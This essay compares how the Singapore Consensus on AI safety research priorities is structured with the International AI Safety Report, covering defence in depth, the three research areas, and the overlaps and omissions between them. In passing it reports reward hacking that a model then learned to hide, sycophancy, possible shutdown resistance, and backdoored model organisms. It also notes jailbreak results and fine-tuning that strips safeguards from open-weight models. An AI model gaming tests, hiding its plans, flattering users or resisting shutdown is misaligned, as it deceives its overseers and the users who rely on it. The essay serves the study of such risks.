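# How the Singapore Consensus organises AI safety research, and what it took from the International AI Safety Report

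## The two documents and the idea of defence in depth

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025; "the Consensus") is a research agenda of about 30 pages. It lists, by subject, the technical problems that scientists would have to work on to make advanced artificial intelligence safer. It came out of a one-day conference in Singapore in April 2025 that brought together more than 100 people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. According to its introduction, its structure was inspired by an older document, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025; "the Report"), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The Report is more than 200 pages long, excluding references, and surveys what scientists know about the abilities and dangers of advanced AI and about ways of reducing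 the dangers.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a shared scientific review of the most advanced AI, and the hosts commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the review would summarise existing research instead of producing new material, identify research priorities, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

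The UK government followed in February 2024 with a set of rules, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They gave the Chair the final decision on the scope, writers and wording. An advisory panel of national nominees would meet at least twice and comment on drafts. If the panel could not agree, the Chair would decide, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

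An interim version came out in May 2024 for a second summit, in Seoul. The full Report followed in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the Report, 96 experts contributed (the UK government's accompanying web page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), rounds this up to 100). They considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Within weeks of that cut-off, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which was so much stronger than its predecessors that Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear the results in mind.

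The International AI Safety Report is organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to address those risks. It keeps to the rule against recommendations even on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It describes their benefits for research and competition, as well as the difficulty of recalling a dangerous model after release, and then tells policymakers that governments will reach different conclusions depending on their priorities.

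### What "33 governments" means

Tegmark and colleagues describe the Report as ["backed by 33 governments"](#)

The figure of "33 governments" is based on the advisory panel, to which 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member. It probably started with the UK government's page, which has the more exact wording "33 countries and intergovernmental organisations". The UN and the OECD are bodies to which governments belong, so "33 governments" overstates the count by at least two. The loose usage had some precedent in a note to the UK government's Bletchley statement, under which "governments" and "countries" can include international organisations.

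A government that backed the Report by nominating an adviser did not necessarily endorse its text, and some nominees were university researchers, not officials. According to its disclaimer, the Report does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor, or the governments that supported it. The independent experts had full discretion over the content. The number of backers therefore measures how many states and organisations took part in the process, and is not evidence that any of them accepts a particular finding.

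*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) later gives the count as "29 national governments". This matches *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which describes a panel of 29 nations and the same three organisations. Most of the apparent fall from 33 comes from leaving those organisations out of the count.

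### The Singapore conference and its document

Singapore's government held the first Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023, which produced 12 questions about the technology's future. The second, on 26 April 2025, was meant to start answering them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the state regulator of the media and digital sector, organised the event, which was held alongside a machine-learning conference that drew some 8,500 people to the city. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told participants that they would "move from questions to action" and draw up a roadmap for safety research. In Teo (2025), *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, she says the day would build on the first conference and the Report.

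The Singapore meeting followed the Paris summit in February, where the United States and the United Kingdom had declined to sign the joint declaration. The next summit, in India, was a year away. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the Consensus, said that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attended the Singapore meeting, along with researchers from Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories.

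An eight-person planning committee that included Bengio prepared a consultation draft before the meeting. The committee collected research proposals from the Report and from other lists of priorities, including those of the UK's AI Safety Institute, the US standards agency NIST and several AI companies. All the participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several rounds of changes. Singapore AISI's web page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which carries the document, is dated 8 May, twelve days after the conference, and describes the document as a "living document" still open to comment.

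Tegmark and colleagues record that the participants in Singapore came from 11 countries, while 30 countries nominated advisers to the Report. Company researchers were more directly involved in the Consensus. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to it, whereas those companies had reviewed the Report from outside.

The word "consensus" in the title also has a limited meaning. The drafters aimed to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and the contributors took part in their individual capacities. Tegmark spoke to Davies of agreement between governments and technology firms, which is more than this process can establish. A topic's inclusion is good evidence that the participants thought it worth studying, but it does not commit their employers to paying for the work or show how each participant would rank the topics.

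### Scope and purpose

Both documents deal with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. This includes familiar chatbots as well as agents, which plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Narrow AI, which does one job or a few similar ones, is not included.

Within this category, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report both distinguish an AI model from an AI system. The model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. The system is the model together with the other components that make it usable, such as an interface or a content filter. In the Report's example, ChatGPT is a system and GPT-4 is the model that powered it. The distinction matters for safety because a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions can either retrain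 the model or leave it unchanged and add a filter that blocks the answer. A test of the model alone would not show the filter's effect.

Tegmark and colleagues also limit the Consensus to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and they exclude research on AI policy. This is in slight tension with the minister's speech, in which Teo hoped safety research would become "real, effective policy". The drafters answer that an agreed list of technical problems gives scientists and policymakers a common basis for discussion. They also acknowledge that technical solutions for general-purpose AI are, in their words, necessary but not sufficient for overall AI safety, which will also depend on whether people put the solutions into practice and build them into wider risk management.

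The documents differ mainly in purpose, since the Report sets out what is known and the Consensus sets out what researchers should study next. On safety testing, for example, the Report finds that existing evaluations are mostly "spot checks" of a system's behaviour in particular situations, and that they often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. In the Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues list work that might reduce this weakness, such as automated tests that change over time and procedures that different organisations could apply in the same way. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of the Singapore authority describe the aim as "a practical, shared research agenda", and Casper and Mindermann call the 2026 Consensus an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report.

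The Bletchley commission had asked for both a summary of research and a statement of research priorities. The Report points out gaps in the literature, in the hope of encouraging further work, but it is organised around evidence and risks, so a funder or laboratory looking for a list of projects would have to extract one from it. The Singapore Consensus in effect extracts that list and adds proposals from elsewhere.

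### Defence in depth

The Consensus borrows its structure from the idea of defence in depth, which the Report describes in section 3.1, an overview of risk management. The Report defines defence in depth there as layering several measures against a risk "in cases where no single existing method can provide safety". It adds that the layers should be independent and overlapping, so that if one fails, others still work. Engineers have long used the strategy in nuclear safety.

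The Report's example of defence in depth comes from infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each reduce the risk of infection, but none is fully effective. Together they reduce the risk substantially, because one measure may stop an infection that gets past another.

A hypothetical example shows why independence matters. If each of three measures stops half of the infections that reach it, and the measures fail independently, one in eight infections gets past all three (½ × ½ × ½). If all three always fail on the same infections, half get through, and the second and third measures add nothing. Real defences usually fall somewhere between these cases, so the number of layers is a poor guide to protection unless one also knows how often the layers fail together.

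Section 3.1 also uses the name "Swiss cheese model". James Reason proposed this model to explain failures in complex systems. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on medical errors, describes each barrier between a hazard and its victim as a slice of cheese, and each weakness in the barrier as a hole. In the model, the holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up.

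The image focuses attention on the whole system rather than on the last person to make a mistake. It also presents failure as a matter of chance, which fits some AI risks better than others. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice and a tired doctor fails to catch it, the holes have lined up by accident. But someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon will look for the holes deliberately and try again after each failure. The Report recommends defence in depth against both kinds of risk, but notes that moderately skilled users can often get around the safeguards on deployed systems.

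For AI, some layers of defence can sit outside the model and the system around it. The Report includes controls on training data, such as keeping certain DNA sequences out of it, and controls on the equipment and reagents that an attacker would need. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might then face a model that had never learned the relevant sequences and, if that barrier failed, a supplier who refused to sell the materials. Data providers, infrastructure providers, developers and users all have a role in maintaining these layers. One AI company has committed to a series of such defences once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction.

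The Report recommends defence in depth for accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but considers it generally not enough for more complex systemic risks, which arise from the wide use of AI across a society. Job losses, for example, may happen because AI systems work as intended, in which case there is no failure for another barrier to stop. The evidence for the strategy is also weaker in AI than the comparison with medicine might suggest, because most risk management practices for general-purpose AI still lack validation and researchers are assessing how well they work.

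The Singapore Consensus adopts the defence-in-depth model and groups its research topics into three areas: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment.

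## The three research areas and where their boundaries fall

Development takes up 11 pages of the edition that Singapore AISI published in May 2025, compared with seven for control and six for risk assessment. Researchers in risk assessment try to find out how severe and how likely a harm is. Those in development work on building a system that behaves as intended, and those in control work on watching a system after its release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

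### Risk assessment

Companies and regulators use risk assessments to decide which dangers to deal with first and whether a system is safe enough to release. They may set a threshold in advance, which is a level of risk at which someone has to act. For example, if tests show that a system can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, its developer may decide not to release it without further safeguards.

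The basic tools are audits and benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. Test conditions differ from real use, and Tegmark and colleagues also point out that different tests of an AI system's values can give very different results because of simple choices in experimental design.

Field tests involve real users. In an "uplift study", researchers compare people who attempt a task with an AI system's help to people who attempt it without. Some AI companies have used these studies to test whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Forecasting deals with harms that have not happened yet, using techniques such as scenario planning and structured ways of combining expert judgements. These techniques are common in fields like nuclear safety but still rare in AI.

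The Singapore Consensus also calls for better measurement in general, and gives a section to metrology, the science of measurement. A test for deception, for example, may reward familiarity with its format, fail to predict how the system behaves in everyday use, or measure something other than deception. More precise measurement would let developers work with smaller safety margins. Insurers already have methods for quantifying risk, but these suit harms with a clear price and can miss dangers that arise when several risks interact.

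Outside auditors need enough access to test a system thoroughly, while its developer wants to protect it from theft. The ideal in the Consensus is "double-blindness", in which the auditor cannot get at the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the auditor runs. Researchers know that secure arrangements of this kind are possible, but still have to work out how much access each type of test requires.

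Assessing dangerous capabilities means finding out what a system can do and how likely it is to do it (its "propensity"). Both are hard to establish. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Failing to find a capability in testing is therefore weak evidence that the system lacks it.

The same distinction applies to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. People might give up control gradually, or a system might undermine it. Researchers look for abilities that would make loss of control possible, such as evading oversight or acquiring money and computing power, and for signs that systems use them. The drafters judged in 2025 that these abilities were growing but still too weak for a system to escape control.

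### Development

The second area follows a sequence from safety engineering in which developers specify what the system should do, validate that specification, design and implement the system, and then verify the result. The glossary distinguishes validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?").

A chatbot that flatters its users illustrates the difference between verification and validation. Suppose a developer specifies that users should approve of the chatbot's answers, and trains it accordingly. The chatbot learns to agree with whatever each user already believes. Users approve, so the chatbot meets its specification and passes verification. It fails validation because users needed accurate answers, which the specification did not require.

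Specification is hard even when only one person's wishes matter. In a case of reward hacking that OpenAI documented, a model found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When OpenAI trained the model to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. Specification is harder still for many people, because they disagree about how AI should behave. Tegmark and colleagues call this disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable", but suggest that AI developers could learn from accepted ways of handling it, such as voting.

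Design and implementation cover everything from choosing training data to assembling the finished system. One research problem is how to avoid giving a system dangerous abilities. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has little autonomy or generality, while a robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. Developers could therefore make a system safer by limiting any one of the three, for instance by removing its knowledge of a hazardous subject.

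Other researchers hope to build systems with guarantees about how they behave. They might extract part of what a model has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove how that code will behave. The Singapore Consensus illustrates the limits of this method with a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not how she recognises her mother.

Researchers can verify a system by attacking it to see whether it fails, examining its internal workings, or proving mathematically that it meets a precise requirement. A proof gives complete certainty only if its assumptions hold, and nobody can yet produce strong proofs about how the most advanced systems behave. Researchers can also test a safety method. They build a "model organism", a model with a deliberate fault such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, and check whether the method finds the fault. The name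 comes from medicine, where researchers give mice a disease to study treatments.

### Control

The Consensus uses "control" in its engineering sense. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the desired temperature, and turns the heating on or off. Engineers call this a feedback loop. For AI, control means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where necessary to keep its behaviour as desired.

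The third area is much broader than the research programme known as "AI control", which concerns safeguards that should work even when an AI system is trying to subvert them. That programme gets one bullet point. Much of the area concerns ordinary tasks, such as spotting customers who misuse a chatbot, though a reader who knows the term from AI safety research could easily expect all of it to be about disobedient AI.

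Work on single systems combines monitoring with intervention. A company might log what an agent does, look for unusual activity, and keep an off-switch. Off-switches also need research, because a system that is driving a car cannot simply stop, and another system has to take over. The Singapore Consensus treats very powerful AI separately, since it might resist shutdown or act too fast for people to follow. It cites the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. If the principle applies here, there are limits to what human supervisors could control, even with AI's help.

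The next part of the area concerns all AI systems rather than a single one. Researchers want to identify AI-generated images and text, trace where a model came from, verify the identity of agents that use websites, and keep track of the specialised hardware on which AI runs. Many of these methods are easy to evade. For example, people can remove a watermark (a hidden signal that marks content as AI-generated) by altering the content. The Singapore Consensus argues that such methods can still be useful, just as fingerprints are useful to forensic scientists even though criminals can avoid leaving them.

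The third area ends with a single paragraph on societal resilience. It covers strengthening economic, biological and information security infrastructure against disruption and misuse, and studying how institutions can adapt to AI systems that act on their own. This work fits the definition of control only loosely, since a hospital that backs up its records in case of an AI-assisted attack is not regulating any AI system's behaviour.

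### How the areas connect

Figure 1, a Venn diagram in the introduction, shows the three areas as overlapping. According to its caption, people make a system behave as desired by designing it well and controlling it afterwards, and they use risk assessment to find out whether they have succeeded. For example, a developer who learns from a test that a chatbot gives dangerous advice can retrain the model, which is development, or monitor its answers and block the bad ones, which is control.

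Information also flows back from monitoring to risk assessment, because records of how people use a deployed system and what goes wrong improve the next assessment. The order of the areas is therefore only a rough guide to the order of the work.

### The bioweapons filter

The caption also gives an example of a safeguard that could belong to more than one area, an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. According to the caption, the filter falls into Area 2 if the system is the language model alone, and into Area 1 if the system includes the filter.

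These numbers are wrong. Area 1 is risk assessment, and a filter that blocks a question does not measure how severe or likely a harm is. If "the system" means only the model, the filter is a form of control, because it sits outside the system, monitors what users send and intervenes. If the system includes the filter, building the filter counts as development, because it is part of designing the system.

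| What counts as the system | Area in the caption | Area under the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The language model alone | 2 (development) | 3 (control) |
| The model and the filter | 1 (risk assessment) | 2 (development) |

The caption would be correct if development were Area 1 and control were Area 2. Perhaps the sentence survived from a draft that numbered the areas differently, although the same caption numbers them correctly a few lines earlier. Casper and Mindermann do not correct the mistake in the 2026 Consensus. They replace the Venn diagram with four labelled boxes, and the filter example goes with it. (The only numbered figure left is still called Figure 2.)

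Fixing the numbers would not settle where filters belong, because elsewhere the drafters treat them both as part of the AI system and as control. The glossary that Singapore AISI published with the text counts content filters among the components of an AI system. But section 3.1.1, on conventional monitoring, treats a content filter as control in its example of a company that uses a classifier to check a chatbot's responses for unsafe text before sending them to the user.

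One could try to reconcile the two passages by timing, although the caption uses a different rule, under which a safeguard's area depends on what counts as the system. The Singapore Consensus says that the second area focuses on the development phase and the third on techniques for use "during and after deployment". Training and testing a filter would then be development, and running it would be control. This rule is workable, but it divides a single safeguard between two areas.

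Other schemes draw a clearer line. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveys technical and societal safeguards. It separates model-level techniques, which change a model's parameters, from system-level techniques, which monitor, filter or restrict inputs and outputs without changing the parameters. A content filter, for example, is system-level. However, this scheme only classifies safeguards. A research agenda also needs a place for work such as measuring risks and deciding what a system should do, so the drafters in Singapore could not simply have adopted it.

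### Red-teaming and incident response

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Section 1.1 covers testing AI systems for harmful behaviour, while section 2.3.1 covers red-teaming tools that look for inputs that cause it. The same experiment could come under either heading. A team that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has learned something about the danger of releasing the chatbot and shown that it violates any specification that forbids such answers. Tegmark and colleagues also propose red-teaming the specification itself, before there is a finished system to attack.

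The 2026 edition makes this overlap more visible. Casper and Mindermann add a cross-reference from the red-teaming section to section 1.1. They also cite one large competition, which found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products, in several places for different purposes. Under risk assessment, it illustrates how people often discover a system's weaknesses only after release. Under design, it shows how hard it is to build a system that resists attack, and under verification, it is an example of attacking by hand.

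Incident response is different because both main passages on it fall within control. Section 3.1.2 covers technical and organisational procedures, such as isolating a faulty component while keeping essential functions running. Section 3.3 covers coordination between everyone who has to detect an incident, respond to it and recover from it. The two differ mostly in scale, and a serious incident would require both. Related work appears in section 3.2, which covers logs and shared incident reports, and in section 1.4, under risk assessment, which considers whether a company has a process for alerting senior managers to worrying behaviour.

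The 2026 edition moved incident response and user monitoring into the new fourth area. Research on whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer moved from verification to control. The 2025 edition already covered all three topics, so a topic's area is partly an editorial choice.

### What the overlaps cost

The main drawback for readers is that they may have to search several sections for work on one topic. Someone who wants to fund adversarial testing and reads only the section on verification will miss related proposals under risk assessment and specification.

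The overlaps would cause more trouble if funders used the areas to track spending. Two countries could support identical work on filters and report it differently, one as development and the other as control. A funder that followed each edition's headings would also record a fall in spending on control when user monitoring moved out of that area, even if every project continued unchanged. This matters because *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by Singapore officials, offers the Consensus as a "common language" as well as a research roadmap. The shared terms will not produce comparable figures unless funders also agree on rules for borderline cases.

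The overlaps do much less harm to the research agenda. A project to make filters more accurate involves the same work under either heading, and the Consensus does not divide funding between the areas. The Consensus also acknowledges that the areas overlap and does not claim that its definitions are better than others. Listing a topic twice is a smaller fault than omitting it, since the agenda is meant to collect worthwhile problems.

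Casper and Mindermann added a guide to the 2026 edition that starts from policy problems and points to the relevant sections. For AI agents in the economy, it lists work in all four areas, including tests of real-world reliability and ways of confirming an agent's identity. A funder with a particular problem can start there without first deciding whether a filter is part of the system.

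## What the Consensus took from the Report, and why it kept this scheme

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, print a line under the title of each research area that names the matching section of the Report. (Song and Xue head the list of the planning committee, and Tegmark and Mindermann head the list of writing coordinators, so the same document can go by either pair of names.)

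| Area of the Consensus | Section of the Report | Title of that section |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3.3 | Risk identification and assessment |
| Development | 3.4.1 | Training more trustworthy models |
| Control | 3.4.2 | Monitoring and intervention |

All three sections come from the Report's last chapter, on risk management. The Consensus has no separate area for the two earlier chapters, which cover what AI can do and what risks it brings.

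The Consensus took more from the Report than the links show. Much of its material on risk assessment also draws on section 3.1 of the Report, the overview of risk management. That section lists techniques from other industries, such as the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires until its members reach a shared view. The Consensus lists several of the same techniques as work that AI researchers should take up. Its section on system safety, which looks at how people, organisations and technical parts interact, also has a counterpart in section 3.1.

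The Consensus takes its focus on general-purpose AI and some of its definitions from the Report. Its definition of an AI system matches the Report's word for word, and its definition of an AI agent is nearly the same. It also quotes the Report on how much experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI.

The Consensus also took the "evidence dilemma" from the Report. A government that acts early against a new risk may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for clear evidence may be unprepared when the harm arrives. The Report treats this as a problem for policymakers, and Bengio's opening note about OpenAI's o3 warns that they will often have to weigh risks before much evidence exists. The Consensus turns the dilemma into a task for researchers, who could use forecasting to study harms before they occur. Better forecasts would help, but someone would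 still have to decide how much evidence is enough, which is one of the policy questions the Consensus leaves out.

### How the use of "defence in depth" changed

A table in section 3.1 of the Report lists defence in depth as one of six practices under risk mitigation, alongside others such as safety by design and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Risk assessment is a separate stage in the table. The Report's section on monitoring also recommends several layers of protection, but all of them fall within what the Consensus calls control.

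The Report treats defence in depth as a way to combine safeguards. Its closest precedent for the Consensus is a remark in the summary of section 3.1 that people are adapting the strategy to AI systems "throughout their lifecycle". The whole Consensus is based on this idea, which it uses mainly to arrange research. It uses the phrase "defence-in-depth model" twice, both times in the introduction, to explain how it sorts the research topics. Its glossary does not define the phrase, and the chapters on the three areas do not mention it again.

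### The people who worked on both documents

Four of the eight members of the planning committee had already worked on the Report, as had two of the five writing coordinators.

| Person | Role in the Report | Role in the Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Planning committee |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead | Writing coordinator |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Writing coordinator |
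| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Planning committee |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | Planning committee |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Planning committee |
| Denise Wong | Singapore's nominee to the advisory panel | Contributor |

At least seven other contributors to the Consensus appear in the Report's credits. They include Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the advisory panel, and David Dalrymple, a senior adviser who works on mathematical guarantees of safety.

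Some of the same people wrote or advised on both the Consensus and the Report, so it is unsurprising that the two documents are similar. For the same reason, the Consensus is only partly independent support for the Report where they agree.

### What the drafters moved

The Consensus separates work before deployment from work during and after it. Timing already played a part in the Report's scheme, although the titles of sections 3.4.1 and 3.4.2 suggest that the Report separates changes to the model from changes to the system around it. The Report's summary of 3.4.2 describes monitors that work "while systems are used", and section 3.4.1 includes measures that leave the model unchanged, such as tools that detect a likely falsehood and warn the user. The Consensus made timing the explicit rule, and several topics that could have fit in either category moved from one to the other.

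One of these was scalable oversight, research on how to supervise AI on tasks the supervisor cannot do or check alone. The Report places it under training. If people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, training a model on their ratings will reward answers that merely look good. In some experiments, a model debates itself and a person judges the debate. According to Bengio, this can help people find the right answers to hard questions, but researchers had seen clear benefits for training in only one simple reading task, and results in mathematics and elsewhere were mixed.

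The Consensus places scalable oversight, which aims to have less capable systems oversee more capable ones, in the category of control. Researchers might, for example, combine several methods of control and estimate how likely the combination is to work. The Consensus also mentions scalable oversight in its section on specification, because a flawed training signal is also a specification problem.

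Section 3.4.2 of the Report discusses methods for explaining a model's behaviour as a way to monitor a system's decisions, and warns that the explanations can be wrong or too simple. The Consensus moves these methods to verification, where researchers use them to check whether a system meets its specification. But watching a model's internal activity while it runs remains part of control, so a researcher who studies the inside of models still has to look under both verification and control.

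The Consensus also splits up one of the Report's proposals, AI that is "safe by design". In the Report, such a system often has a specification of which outcomes to avoid, a "world model" that predicts the results of possible actions, and a verifier that checks each action before the system takes it. The Consensus covers world models under design and mathematical proof under verification. It classes as control a related proposal by Bengio and others, "Scientist AI", for a system that would block an agent's unsafe actions.

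### What they left out and what they added

The clearest omission is privacy. Section 3.4.3 of the Report covers technical methods for protecting it in about six pages, and the Consensus has no matching section. The Consensus mentions privacy as one of the effects of AI that field tests should measure, and as a difficulty in tracking how people use AI. Its section on secure testing is mainly about companies' secrets.

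The Report later moved in a similar direction. The 2026 Report, by Bengio and colleagues, was published nine months after the Consensus and concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It lists privacy, bias, copyright and environmental impacts as subjects that the 2025 edition covered but that are now outside its focus.

The Consensus also gives public participation less attention than the Report does. Section 3.3 of the Report treats it as necessary for good risk assessment and describes "crowd audits", in which everyday users work together to find harms in AI products. The Consensus does little more than call for "interdisciplinarity, and inclusion" in studies of AI's effects on society.

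The Consensus's largest addition to the structure is the sequence of specification, validation, design and verification. The Report discusses many of the same problems in section 3.4.1, including flattery, mistakes by human raters and "jailbreaks" (requests that get round a model's safeguards), but it does not arrange them as steps in building a system. The sequence gives more prominence to whether developers have asked for the right behaviour.

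The Consensus also gives monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem its own section. The Report had covered one part of this, tools that detect AI-generated content, in its general section on monitoring.

Another new section covers controlling artificial general intelligence, which the glossary defines as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human level. The Report examines loss of control as a risk, but none of its risk management headings is specifically about controlling such systems. The Consensus adds research on containing them and on "corrigibility", which means ensuring that a system lets an authorised person shut it down or change its goals.

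The Report treats open-weight models as a policy question, weighing the risks and benefits of releasing them, while Song and colleagues focus on the technical problem of making such models resist tampering. They note that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo existing protections.

### The reasons the drafters gave

The Singapore Consensus says little about why it uses these three areas. It names the Report as the inspiration for its structure and describes the sequence within development as a "classic safety engineering framework", which explains that area but not the other two.

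The Singapore Consensus also notes that the authors it draws on use definitions and classifications that do not match, so it fixes its own terms without claiming that they are better. This mismatch is a good reason to choose one scheme and apply it consistently, but it does not favour any particular scheme. Neither edition compares the three areas with an alternative or records that the participants discussed one.

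### Other likely reasons

The simplest explanation is probably that reusing the Report's structure would have saved time. Mindermann and Casper had recently finished work on the Report, which had sections on assessment, training and monitoring, and the planning committee needed a draft for a conference three months after the Report was published.

The governments that had nominated advisers to the Report would also have been familiar with its structure. This is a plausible reason for reusing the structure, but the familiarity would have been a benefit even if no one had planned it.

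The drafters may also have wanted a scheme that did not take sides on which danger is worst. Their contributors included staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for its work on the dangers of superintelligence, and of Humane Intelligence, which organises public testing of AI systems for problems such as bias. People with such different concerns can still agree on whether a method belongs before or after deployment. The scheme is not completely neutral, however, since it has a section on controlling superintelligence but none specifically on discrimination.

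A fourth possibility is that the areas separate research that rivals can share from research they would rather keep to themselves. The Consensus calls the shareable work "areas of mutual interest" and compares it to Boeing and Airbus collaborating on aviation safety. It labels four examples in the main text. Risk thresholds and some research on dangerous capabilities fall under assessment, while incident records and evaluations of companies' risk management fall under control. None falls under development, where one might expect companies to compete most directly.

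This pattern is weak evidence of a motive. The drafters say they did not label every example, and in their introduction they expect opportunities for cooperation in all three areas. The 2026 Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds two examples from development: shared filters that remove harmful material from training data, and managing the risks of open-weight models. A company can also share some findings on a topic and withhold others. For instance, it might warn its rivals that a new system could help criminals, but keep secret the methods that bring out the system's most dangerous abilities.

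### Two alternatives

Besides the Report, the drafters drew on 13 other sources, which offered different ways to organise the subject.

One alternative was to follow the steps of risk management. NIST has a well-known framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Consensus cites a different NIST document, guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, but the Report contains a comparable scheme. Its five stages are identifying risks, assessing them, judging whether they are acceptable, reducing them and governing the process.

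These stages would have shown more clearly who has to make decisions. They would have separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it, and governance would have included matters such as documentation and whistleblower protection. The stages might also have helped with the "build-then-test" culture described in the Report as a fault in AI development, in which companies assess risks late and separately from their efforts to reduce them. Making assessment an area of its own could reinforce that habit, although the drafters place it first and say it should inform the other two areas.

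The five stages, however, would have divided a research agenda unevenly. Almost all the research in development and control is meant to reduce risk, so about 18 of the Consensus's 24 pages on research would have fallen into one stage. Much of the governance stage would have been empty, because the Consensus excludes policy research.

The other alternative was to organise research by type of danger. *An approach to technical AGI safety and security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper that the drafters also cite, distinguishes misuse, misalignment (a system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions), mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on the first two.

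This arrangement makes it easier to see whether a particular danger has enough defences. A filter that blocks questions about weapons, for example, may help against misuse but does little to stop a system that evades its supervisors. A policymaker worried about one of these dangers could read the relevant chapter and see what research is missing.

If each danger had its own chapter, methods that help with several dangers, such as red-teaming and interpretability, would have to be repeated across chapters or placed in one where some readers would miss them. The drafters would also have had to decide which dangers deserved chapters, and the contributors might have found that harder to agree on than a list of methods. The three areas were a sensible choice for a document that had to win broad support quickly, although they make gaps in protection against any one danger harder to see.

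The 2026 Consensus partly makes up for this with a guide organised by policy problem, which gives readers a second way to navigate the same scheme.

### A "complement" to which edition?

The Consensus said in 2025 that it "builds on" the Report. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues used the phrase "agenda-focused complement", which suggests instead that both publications are continuing.

By then the two documents had also become more alike. The 2026 Report divides technical safeguards into methods for developing safer models, monitoring and control during deployment, and tools for monitoring the ecosystem. The 2025 Consensus has a similar arrangement, and both place interpretability with model development. Casper worked on both documents, so the similarity may come from shared authorship rather than a decision to copy the Consensus.

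However, the 2026 Consensus still names the 2025 edition of the Report as its inspiration in its introduction, and its chapter references mix that edition with the newer one.

| Area of the 2026 Consensus | Reference | In the 2025 Report | In the 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3.3 | Risk identification and assessment | Technical safeguards and monitoring |
| Development | 3.4.1 | Training more trustworthy models | Not in the contents list; 3.4 covers open-weight models |
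| Control | 3.3.2 | Not in the contents list | Not in the contents list |
| Societal resilience | 3.5, marked "2026" | Not in the contents list | Building societal resilience |

The references for risk assessment and development still follow the 2025 edition, while the one for societal resilience follows the 2026 edition. The reference for control is probably a partial update, since the unnumbered second part of section 3.3 in the 2026 Report covers monitoring and control during deployment.

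These errors do not affect the research proposals, but they make the two documents harder to use together. A reader who looks up section 3.3 of the current Report for evidence on risk assessment will find a discussion of training methods and content filters. That evidence is more likely to be in section 3.2, on risk management practices.

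## Whether three research areas make layered defences

The Consensus does not explain how the idea of defence in depth leads to a research agenda with three areas. The reasoning is probably something like this:

1. No single safety method is reliable enough on its own.
2. Different methods fail at least partly independently, so one can stop a harm that another has missed.
3. Risk assessment, development and control each supply methods of this kind.
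4. Research in all three areas will therefore make AI safer than research in only one.

### No method is reliable enough

There is good evidence that any single safeguard can fail. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who had ten attempts could get past the safeguards on major new models about half the time, although the success rate had been falling. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues more generally that there is a limit to how reliable any method can become, because every method depends on people who write code and machines that run it, and both make errors.

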